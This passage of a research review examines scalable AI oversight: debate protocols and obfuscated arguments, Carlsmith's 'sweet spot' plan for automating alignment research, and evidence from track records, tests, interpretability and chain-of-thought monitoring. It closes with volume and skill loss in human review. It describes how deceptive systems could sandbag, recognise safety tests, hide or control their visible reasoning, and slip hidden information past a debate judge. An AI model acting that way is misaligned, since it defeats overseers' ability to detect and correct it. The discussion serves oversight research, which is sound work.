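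Some debate procedures work without assuming that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) found procedures in which the honest debater needs little more computation than the original task took, even against an opponent with unlimited resources. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. One of their examples is a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and paying lawyers to read every draft during training would be far too expensive. One debater, Alice, writes out her whole chain of reasoning, predicting what a person would say wherever a step depends on human judgement. The other debater, Bob, picks one step, and a person judges only that step.

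After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would run these debates without a human judge. People would trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected, so Bob would hold the veto.

### Computations with no transcript that a person could check

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her reasoning in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up by the same researchers, responds to the objection that some computations have no such steps. It argues that human judgement is itself a computation and that, on a widely held assumption, one kind of computer can imitate another with only a moderate slowdown. So some human-readable version of the computation should exist.

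But a moderate slowdown can be far too much. If the number of steps in the human-readable version is the square of the number the AI takes, a million steps become a trillion. The AI may also have learned shortcuts from its training data, and fully justifying one shortcut could take an explanation about as long as the data.

Human experts have a similar problem. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on their experiments, Barnes and Christiano observe that experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something even when they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. They rely on concepts they trust from long experience. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) criticises the theory more broadly for treating AI's advantage as a matter of computing power when learning should be at its centre. If the control-room system chooses certain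 settings because they resemble thousands of others that worked, it may have no chain of reasoning to write out.

The debaters could instead break the argument into large parts and spell out only the part in dispute, as they did with the simulation, so that nobody has to write out the whole argument. But this works only if Bob can tell which part is wrong.

### Arguments in which neither side can find the flaw

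Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument whose fatal error was very hard to locate, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. They call this an obfuscated argument.

A simple example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that it has no prime factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob can run a quick test that proves the number has factors, so he knows that one of her two statements is false. To say which one, he would have to locate a factor, and neither of them can do that. Splitting the range again doesn't help, because he can only guess which part contains a factor, whereas in the storm simulation he could calculate the right midpoint.

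Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work in a real debate, because a judge could learn to distrust it. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. A debater builds an argument of this kind by picking a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. She asserts the subclaim, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process with many others. Some of the subclaims will be false, but she doesn't know which, so her opponent can't find out from her.

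Suppose an argument has 1,000 necessary steps, exactly one of which is false. A judge who checks a step at random will find it correct 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for an honest argument. She would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for such checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it contained many flaws. They thought many important decisions had no argument of either kind.

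In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded by changing Bob's task. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now gives each subclaim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the subclaim she picked, until a person judges the last one. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more when the error is bigger.

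If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, Bob can give each one a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error falls to about one point, so she gains almost nothing. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can win on average against false arguments with computing effort comparable to Alice's. Their bound on that effort contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims this factor is about a billion, so the result is useful only when Alice splits her claims into a few parts at a time.

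An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most ρ·ε, for some fairly small number ρ. The original proof had an error in its definition of stability, which three of its authors corrected. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

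*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob may either challenge one subclaim or win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose the parties agree to believe a claim if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If most do not, at most 49 papers support the claim, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false one would overturn it, and Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

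With three levels of such claims, there could be 99³, or about 970,000, items at the bottom. Each random attempt gives Bob at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one, so 300 attempts would catch a false claim about 99% of the time. Honesty is now each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The 2025 protocol guarantees this only on average across questions, and Bob's winning strategy there depends on Alice's.

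Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, as all earlier theoretical work on debate did. Further progress would need assumptions about how people judge. The theory also assumes that the parties have agreed on a sound way to combine the evidence. If 40 of the 66 papers used the same faulty data, counting them as independent evidence would be a mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 post, argues that debate may fail on research questions partly because it has no good method for combining correlated evidence.

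### When the judge makes mistakes

In most of these proofs, the judge is a program that consults people and makes no errors in its own checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead treats the person as the checker. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person performs the check incorrectly, and users must supply both rates for each application.

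Random mistakes are the easier kind to deal with, because people can ask the same question several times. Doubly-efficient debate has a version for this, though the cost can be very high. As Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set it out, the judge settles a disputed step by collecting

192 · (150K)² · log 100

independent answers, where K measures how strongly the final result depends on errors in single steps. If K is 1, that is roughly 20 million answers. Researchers rarely try to keep such constants small in a first proof, so better protocols may need far fewer. But a number of judgements that doesn't grow with the task can still be more than anyone could afford.

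Asking people again doesn't help if they consistently make the same mistake. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues) warns that human evaluators' biases can cause such systematic errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) suggests a partial remedy when people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly and nobody knows which ones. In a debate where Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, Bob may replace the human answers on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice then wins only with an argument that would survive any errors on up to that fraction of questions.

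As Irving acknowledges, the weak point is which questions the fraction is measured over. An engineer who is wrong about 1% of the questions in her normal work could be wrong about most of those that reach her in a debate, if the debaters have learned which kinds of questions she gets wrong.

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no known right answer. Irving replied that larger teams of experts with more time could sometimes supply better answers to compare with. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this would set the safety margin by what is competitive rather than what is safe.

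### Winning honestly with a hidden aim

A misaligned system can pursue its own ends even in a debate that reaches the right verdict. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can often choose among many true statements that would all win, so it can pick those that also serve another purpose. In the control room, Alice might correctly defend the relay settings with accurate examples that also make the engineer less confident in the manual controls. The engineer would approve a good proposal but may be less able to judge the next one.

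Holland and colleagues' mathematical model uses the version of doubly-efficient debate in which Alice reports probabilities. She can deviate slightly from the true values without losing the debate, so she can use the deviations to convey information about something the judge never asked about. Each deviation conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An honest debater doesn't lose in this model, but rewarding correct verdicts doesn't fully determine what a winning debater does. They propose checking for deviations that persist over several rounds, which limits this strategy but gives the judge more work.

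### When the comprehension gap stops mattering

If debate worked as its theory describes, a reviewer could safely approve proposals that she didn't understand as a whole. This would require at least the following:

1. The dispute ends in a question that she can judge, about evidence that neither side can fake.
2. An AI system that is able to expose a harmful proposal is actually trying to do so.
3. The argument is short enough for a debater to write out in full, or robust enough to survive a few errors.
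4. She is rarely wrong about the questions that the debaters bring to her.
5. People can tolerate the harm from the mistakes that remain.

Plans for the physical world often fail the first condition. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate the result of a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. The engineer can check a step of the simulation today, but can't see how the real grid behaves in the storm until it is too late to refuse the plan.

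The second condition fails whenever one AI system both makes the proposal and explains it, an arrangement researchers call consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that people who use AI at work often work this way. In experiments, judges have been less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Adding a second system helps only if it tries to win the debate. Two copies of the same misaligned system might both try to get the harmful settings approved unless training had removed that tendency.

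Even when a game has an honest solution, it isn't clear that training can reliably find it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator to play such a game on questions about long texts. The two systems settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information, and they didn't become more truthful. Both were language models with about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so larger ones might do better.

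Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, so they construct procedures in which a judge questions a single untrusted system. One group of these procedures works for computations whose result stays the same if a small share of the human answers are wrong. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this more efficient by resetting the system to a saved state between questions, so that it can't adapt its answers to what the judge has already asked. In their test, the judge needed about 76 queries for a computation that would otherwise have taken 67 million, though an image classifier stood in for the human. The guarantee fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

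The robustness requirement is especially restrictive for safety claims. The claim that the relay settings are safe may require 340 subclaims, one for each substation, to all be true. If each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 34%. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' terms, ρ is 340, and prover–estimator debate offers an honest Alice no useful guarantee for such an argument. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient procedure with a single untrusted system can work for all computations, because the result may depend on every answer. Ordinary debate could still expose the harmful setting, but only if Bob can find it. Engineers might sometimes make the claim more robust by changing the plan. For example, if the data centre had a manual switch that the AI system couldn't affect, operators could cut the centre's power even if several claims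 about the relays were false.

The fifth condition matters because debate is meant to make errors rare but can't rule them out. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), restricts its argument to situations where a few bad decisions can do only limited damage. Its example is an AI system that does research in an offline data centre, which people reset after each task. Retraining continues throughout to keep the system from drifting away from honest behaviour. The argument also needs evidence that the system didn't avoid strategies during training to keep people from reinforcing them, and UK AISI says that nobody yet knows how to obtain this reliably. Its researchers didn't think they could make a strong case for safety on this basis at the time, even for the offline data centre. The relay settings would be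 a harder case, since one bad decision could black out a region before anyone could retrain the system.

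## The case for a limited period in which human checks protect

Debate would ideally let people check AI systems no matter how capable they became. A more modest plan relies on human checks for a limited period and uses that time to prepare for when those checks stop working. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a range of AI capability the "sweet spot". Systems in this range could greatly improve people's ability to deal with dangerous AI but couldn't disempower humanity, given the precautions in place.

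Carlsmith worries about a feedback loop in which AI does more and more of the work of making AI more capable. If people had to do the safety work alone, they would soon fall behind unless developers slowed down a great deal. He therefore wants AI to do safety work too. It could do alignment research, make software harder for a rogue AI to break into, forecast risks, and help rival companies or governments agree on limits that each side can verify. One version of the plan has five steps:

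1. Reach the sweet spot, or create it with better precautions.
2. Stay there for as long as possible.
3. Get the AI systems to do the useful safety work they are capable of.
4. Do a great deal of that work.
5. Hope that the situation is much better afterwards.

Any of these steps may be hard. Staying in the sweet spot means holding back from building more capable systems just when existing ones could help to build them quickly. If developers will only pause for a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for doing so in the sweet spot. AI could contribute less during an earlier pause, and during a later one people would be working with systems that could already take over. But he admits that a promise to stop at the last moment invites scepticism, and that early restraint might make it easier to hold back later.

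The sweet spot differs from the protective window. An AI system that can't take over the world might still be able to black out a region. A system may also be in the sweet spot because of precautions that don't depend on anyone understanding its proposals, such as a manual switch that cuts power to its data centre. Human checks matter mostly at the third step, because people gain little from an AI's safety research if they can't tell good work from sabotage.

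The sweet spot may not exist, since systems capable enough to help this much might already be capable enough to take over. Or AI might pass through the range too quickly for anyone to benefit. As Carlsmith understands it, MIRI's leaders think that human researchers can't solve the alignment problem unaided, and that people would first have to enhance human intelligence. A commenter on his essay objected that capability isn't a single scale and that each developer has its own limit to what it can handle safely. Carlsmith replied that he had left such complications out on purpose. The differences between developers matter for vetoes, though, because careful review at one company doesn't protect against a system that another company releases.

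What Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone" lies beyond the sweet spot. AI systems in this zone could disempower humanity, and people rely on them not to. A veto no longer protects against these systems, because they could act without approval.

### From automated research to hand-off

Carlsmith's next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is about the kind of safety work he considers most important. The goal is an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), adapting a term from Leike.

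He argues that this goal can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human), because an aligned superintelligence would meet the goal too. It may well be much easier. People who could never align a superintelligence on their own might be able to build a trustworthy AI researcher, which could then help them align one.

Reaching this goal doesn't mean that people can stop checking. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Before then, AI might do all the research while people read the results and step in only if they find a problem. Results wouldn't have to wait for approval, but people would have to find any problem before it was too late to correct.

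After hand-off, nobody is left to catch a bad result. People therefore need to find good reasons to trust the AI systems before hand-off, while their own checks still work.

### Judging the work and judging where it came from

Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines a piece of work directly, from process-focused evaluation, which considers what produced it. A physicist can judge a textbook on string theory by reading it and working through its claims. Someone who can't follow the mathematics can still ask who wrote it, what reputation they have, and whether other physicists reviewed it.

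Most real judgements mix the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi because the story is detailed and consistent, but she is also assuming something about Bob, namely that he couldn't have invented a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager's code review may be good enough to catch an employee's honest mistakes but not bugs he has hidden on purpose. The review can still be adequate if she has other reasons to think he isn't hiding any.

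People can judge very few outputs without knowing anything about their source. If an AI factors a number, anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. Carlsmith doubts that tests on a solar cell would be enough if an arbitrarily capable and hostile AI had designed it, even though such tests look equally objective. People trust these tests partly because ordinary companies make solar cells.

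He is also unsure how far methods such as debate can extend output-focused evaluation. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't judge new research in string theory, even if the task were divided into small parts and AI systems debated the important points in front of them. Expert physicists might likewise be unable to judge superhuman physics. He thinks research at the level of top human experts should be substantially easier to check, and his plan requires only this level of research at first.

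The less people can learn from an AI system's proposals, the more they need to know about the system itself. If they will accept at most one harmful approval in every 100,000 proposals, and their reviewer misses 1% of harmful proposals, they can use a system that makes one harmful proposal in 1,000. If the reviewer misses half, the system can make only one in 50,000, and if she misses all of them, only one in 100,000.

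The lower rates are much harder to establish. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. It would take about 3,000 harmless proposals in a row to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of a system's proposals are harmful, and about 300,000 to show that fewer than 1 in 100,000 are. Someone also has to recognise a harmful proposal to count it, even if only from its consequences. A reviewer who can no longer do this can't add to the record, so the trials have to come from cases that people can still judge.

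### What can stand in for understanding

The engineer can't follow the relay settings as a whole, but she might approve them on other evidence. The system may have a good track record or have behaved well in tests. Researchers may have inspected its internal workings, or someone may have read the reasoning it wrote before it answered. Carlsmith describes the underlying problem as one of generalisation, because people want to know how an AI will behave where they can't check its work, given how it behaves where they can.

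#### Track record

If people can check physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train an AI on the first level and test it on the second. If it does well, they have some reason to expect good work on the third. This is useful evidence about an AI that isn't trying to mislead anyone, but Carlsmith says the method fails with a deceptive one.

In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares the problem to Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on doping but turned out to have an unusually sophisticated way of hiding his doping. He also compares it to King Lear, who gave his kingdom to the daughters who flattered him. Even sincere good behaviour under supervision may not last once those being supervised hold power.

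Carlsmith replies that people often make sound predictions about situations they haven't observed. For example, he can be confident that Bob wouldn't stab him if handed a butcher's knife, even if he has never handed Bob one. That seems right, but part of his confidence comes from long experience of other people with knives, and nobody has comparable experience of AI systems that could take over and chose not to.

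#### Behavioural tests

Tests can cover situations that a track record leaves out. Before trusting the control-room system, its developers could place it in thousands of simulated control rooms, including some where it had a chance to protect its own power supply. They could vary the details and look for patterns in its behavior. Carlsmith points out that psychologists can't do anything like this with people.

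Test results are weaker evidence if the system can tell a test from real use. OpenAI says that its newer models often can, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Suppose one system in ten is deceptive and every honest system passes a certain test. If the test catches 80% of deceptive systems, a pass lowers the chance that a system is deceptive from 10% to about 2%. If it catches only 10%, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%.

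A deceptive system might also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a particular problem for Carlsmith's plan because developers need to know how capable a system is to tell whether it is still in the sweet spot. If a system hid its abilities, they could think it was still in the sweet spot after it had left.

#### Inspection of the internals

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network. If it could reveal what an AI was trying to do, people could establish that the AI was doing its honest best on work they couldn't evaluate. More limited tools might still rule out certain kinds of deception. Carlsmith cites progress from 2025, including a study that traced how a model worked backwards to a false answer and another that tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective. He notes that even Yudkowsky, who is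 generally pessimistic about checking alignment research, makes an exception for interpretability because people can see whether the results are good.

These tools would be less reliable if an AI could alter its own internal states to produce false readings. Developers can also spoil the evidence by training a system until the tool stops detecting deception, since this may remove the deception or only teach the system to hide it. Carlsmith recommends distinguishing this kind of training from using a detection method only to check the finished system, which puts much less pressure on the system to evade detection.

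#### Visible reasoning

Many AI models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) recommends reading it when a model's decisions are difficult to supervise directly. The chain of thought is an attractive substitute for understanding the proposal itself because it is in ordinary language. If the control-room system wrote that its settings would keep the data centre running against the operators' wishes, the engineer could veto them without understanding the details of the other 340 substations.

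A model's chain of thought might leave out what led to its answer. The 2026 paper *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* lists five conditions that must all hold for chain-of-thought monitoring to work, including that the monitor catches the harm. If each condition had an independent 95% chance of holding, all five would hold about 77% of the time.

The engineer might not see the model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI gives outside users summaries of its models' reasoning, and some of Anthropic's models omit the reasoning by default. So she might have to rely on the developer's monitoring. Brodsky writes in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (2026) that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong, which is when a reviewer who can't judge a proposal most needs monitoring.

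### Visible reasoning in late 2026

At the end of 2025, this evidence looked fairly good. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* compared leading models and found most of them "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and rewarding models for good results during training (reinforcement learning) hadn't made monitoring much harder.

The outlook worsened during 2026. In May, drawing on interviews with 25 experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at UK AISI warned in *Loss of Oversight* that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode unless people acted to preserve them. By December, UK AISI had looked for this erosion in its pre-release tests of new models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster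 than the researchers had expected.

Visible reasoning is one example. UK AISI's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), describes models that increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when researchers ask them to. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon model is harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reports that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model has become markedly harder to monitor.

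These findings don't mean that models usually hide their reasoning. As 凤凰网 points out, UK AISI tested models' control over their reasoning by giving them explicit instructions, and its report has no figures on how often models exercise that control in ordinary use. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes a lot of reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, and it warns that the amount of misbehaviour monitors can reliably catch may fall in future.

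This is awkward for a plan that depends on process-focused evidence becoming stronger as human review weakens, because at least one important kind of that evidence is becoming weaker too. In 2025, Carlsmith thought that the models of the day were quite unlikely to be scheming (deceiving people to gain power), and that the first AI able to do top alignment research might not scheme either if developers built it in a similar way. That could still be true, but visible reasoning now provides less complete evidence for it.

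### Refusing a system because of its test results

Tests can still give people a reason to refuse an AI system whose workings they don't understand. If a model deceives its testers, its developer can withhold it even without knowing what inside the model led to the deception.

Such a refusal vetoes a whole system instead of a single proposal, and it relies on how the system behaves in tests. A deceptive model with the goal of being released would try to do well on those tests, so a bad result is usually a better reason to refuse than a good result is to approve.

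A company that shelves one model will also normally try another. Even a test that catches four in five misaligned models would probably miss at least one if five such models were tested independently. Developers can reduce this risk by finding out why a model failed and by holding back some tests when they correct it.

### Whether the comprehension gap has only moved

One objection to process-focused evaluation is that people don't understand the process either. The engineer who couldn't follow a file of relay settings would now have to judge how a company trained a huge neural network, whether its tests were realistic, and what its interpretability tools had measured. She would probably leave this to specialists, but even they don't fully understand such networks. If they use other AI systems to help, they need reasons to trust those systems too.

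Carlsmith accepts part of this. A case for trusting an AI that does research has to combine many kinds of evidence into one assessment of risk, and no experiment can settle whether people have combined the evidence correctly. He quotes Yudkowsky, who complains that people spent ten years arguing over whether he or Christiano was right about alignment, even though both men were honest. Yudkowsky expects people to do worse at judging arguments from AI systems that might be lying.

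The best reply is that people can test a process many times and measure how often it fails, even if they don't understand every part of it. The relay settings will go through the storm only once, and by then it will be too late to refuse them. Before that, people can test the system that produced the settings in a million simulated storms, and what they learn about it applies to all its later proposals.

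Researchers can test their evaluation methods in the same way. They can train a model to have a hidden aim and see whether auditors can find it. Carlsmith suggests giving physicists who know little string theory an AI that can do string theory research, and seeing whether they can use it to reproduce recent results that developers kept out of its training. Researchers could also insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether AI help lets people find more of them. AI could do most of this work, and much of it could run at computer speed.

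Repeated testing helps less if all the tests have the same weakness. Ten independent tests that each catch half of deceptive systems would together miss only about one in a thousand. But if one deceptive system in ten can recognise every test, even a hundred tests will miss at least a tenth of deceptive systems. Hidden aims that researchers plant may also be easier to find than aims that arise by accident during training.

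Carlsmith says that if people can't rule out scheming, they have to rely more on checking the AI's output. They could still use AI for research that experiments or proofs can test, though he is less hopeful about work that people can judge only by thinking about it. He calls getting safety research from scheming systems scary, and thinks people should first look for another plan, such as holding off on building more capable AI. If they do use scheming systems, he thinks they should use the research to rule out scheming as soon as possible.

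Repeated tests also take time, and developers keep changing the systems. Evidence about one model applies only partly to its successor, which may have new abilities and may be better at recognising tests. If a new model arrives every few months, people may have to approve it before they have learned much about the last one. A pause in the sweet spot would let people test the same systems for longer and improve the tests before anything more capable had to pass them.

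## The case that volume and lost skill defeat human review first

The engineer had until the evening to judge one set of relay settings. If the system sent her a new set every ten minutes, she would have to decide on most of them without reading them, even if she could understand any one of them in an hour. Some researchers expect human review to fail in this way first. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output could overwhelm people long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

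Reviewers may receive more proposals than they can read. They may also lose the skill to judge them, or never acquire it. Checking a proposal properly may take as long as doing the work, leaving little reason to use AI for it.

### More proposals than anyone can read

The discerning reviewer in the earlier table refuses 80% of harmful proposals and 10% of good ones. If 1,000 proposals reach her, 50 of them harmful, she may have time to read only 100. With her judgement unchanged, she will see about five harmful ones and stop four. If she approves the other 900 unread, 46 harmful proposals get through, and about 4.7% of everything she approves is harmful, compared with 5% if there were no review at all.

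AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, make this situation common. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that an agent's user must do her own work and authorise the agent's actions at the same time. Meanwhile, the agent produces plans, reasoning and messages to other programs faster than she can read them. Users who get a steady stream of approval requests stop looking closely at what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue.

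Attention also suffers when harmful proposals are rare. If one proposal in 1,000 is harmful and the engineer reads 16 a day, she will meet a harmful one about once every three months. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites experiments in which even highly motivated people lost attention after about half an hour of watching a display where little happened. Reading proposals is more active, so it may hold attention for longer, but the reviewer still gets very little practice at finding harmful ones.

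Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could get worse over time. Tired users approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so training on their approvals would reward output that people don't examine. The paper presents this feedback loop as a possibility that researchers have not measured.

Organisations can reduce reviewers' workload by asking for approval only of consequential actions, grouping related actions into one review, and using ordinary software to check whatever needs no judgement. But each measure requires someone to decide in advance which proposals don't need a person's attention, and a misaligned system that knew the rule could put its harmful changes among those proposals.

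### Skill that reviewers lose or never gain

Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where automation left operators to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and operators learn how a plant behaves only by running it and seeing the results. An operator who takes over in an emergency needs more skill than usual and may have less. Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack that experience. The most reliable systems might need the largest investment in training, because they gave operators the least practice.

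Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writes none herself. At some point she may no longer notice a missing clause.

Some experimental evidence comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, for which Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs using Trio. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write both programs in full. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

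The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper puts the difference at 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was about three quarters of a standard deviation, and if AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred experiments. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. Its largest deficit was in debugging, the skill a reviewer most needs. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to people without AI running into more errors and having to fix them.

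How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%, and the four who kept asking it to find and fix errors averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were already better programmers.

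The experiment measured how well people learned something new in about an hour. It is relevant to Bainbridge's worry about later generations, but it doesn't show that experienced engineers lose what they already know. The assistant was a chatbot that people had to question, and Shen and Tamkin think the loss is probably greater with agents, which can do the job without being asked questions.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as the systems change. Still, lost skill looks easier to prevent than a gap in ability. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on a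 simulator, though no simulator can include faults that nobody has thought of. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend regular work without AI, and suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This would reveal a decline in skill before a real error did.

### Checking an analysis by redoing it

A skilled reviewer may still gain little from AI if she has to repeat its work to check it. Relins and Birks (2026) make this argument about the police in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. Older AI tools did one narrow job, such as estimating whether two photographs show the same person. Researchers could measure how often such a tool was wrong, and an officer could combine its answer with what she knew about the case without checking the tool's workings.

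A general-purpose model can read a case file and write the assessment that a police officer would have written. To find an error in it, she has to either know the correct assessment already, in which case she didn't need the AI, or work it out and so do the job herself. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can't have both the full time savings and meaningful human review of the same work.

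This goes too far as a general rule, because an officer can spot a wrong date, or look up the one statement a summary cites, without redoing the whole analysis. The argument is much stronger for omissions. If a summary of a 200-page file leaves out one remark by one witness, nothing in the summary reveals it, and the officer may have to read all 200 pages to find it.

If checking work takes a fraction v of the time needed to do it, a full-time reviewer can properly check 1/v times as much as she could have produced. Relins and Birks describe the case where v is 1, so reviewing the work takes as long as doing it and saves no time. If v is a quarter, she can properly check four times as much as she could have produced, and anything beyond that goes through with less scrutiny or none.

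A police force might respond by checking only high-stakes work. Relins and Birks object that the stakes depend on who uses a document later. A routine incident summary becomes high-stakes when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is at risk. They want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until researchers have developed methods for evaluating it on particular police tasks and have results from using them. They rely on argument and other people's research, and didn't measure how well officers review AI's work.

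### AI-written code

The companies that develop AI are a good place to look for these problems because they use it so heavily. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate productivity. But an engineer who spent all day writing code in 2024 and all day reviewing it in 2026 could fully check eight times as much only if checking a line took an eighth of the time it takes to write one.

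Anthropic warns that if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". An automated reviewer, itself a version of Claude, already reads proposed changes. In a test on past incidents, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them before those bugs reached users. This helps catch unintentional mistakes, but it moves part of the reviewing from people to AI. One employee describes days when everything breaks and "I don't understand why". Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, says he barely looks at raw code any more.

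Remarks like these don't show how common the problem is. Bodkin and colleagues measured human review in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can examine before they are added to a project. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in general use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

| | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
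|---|---|---|
| Accepted pull requests that a second person reviewed, no AI use detected | 77–78% | 79% |
| The same, AI use detected | – | 71% |
| The same, accounts that submit very large numbers | 44–55% | 20% |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines, no AI use detected | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| The same, AI use detected | – | 1.4 |

People still review most pull requests, but they leave far fewer comments per line of code. The comment rate also fell by about half or more in the 332 projects that were active throughout, so new projects with looser habits don't explain the decline. Over the same period, the median regular contributor nearly tripled their code submissions.

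The monthly figures also show that reviewers haven't become idle. Excluding the very active accounts, they made about 18,000 comments a month on 4.5 million lines of reviewed code in early 2024, and about 37,000 comments on 21 million lines in June 2026. Comments doubled while the amount of code grew nearly fivefold, which is what one would expect if volume were the problem.

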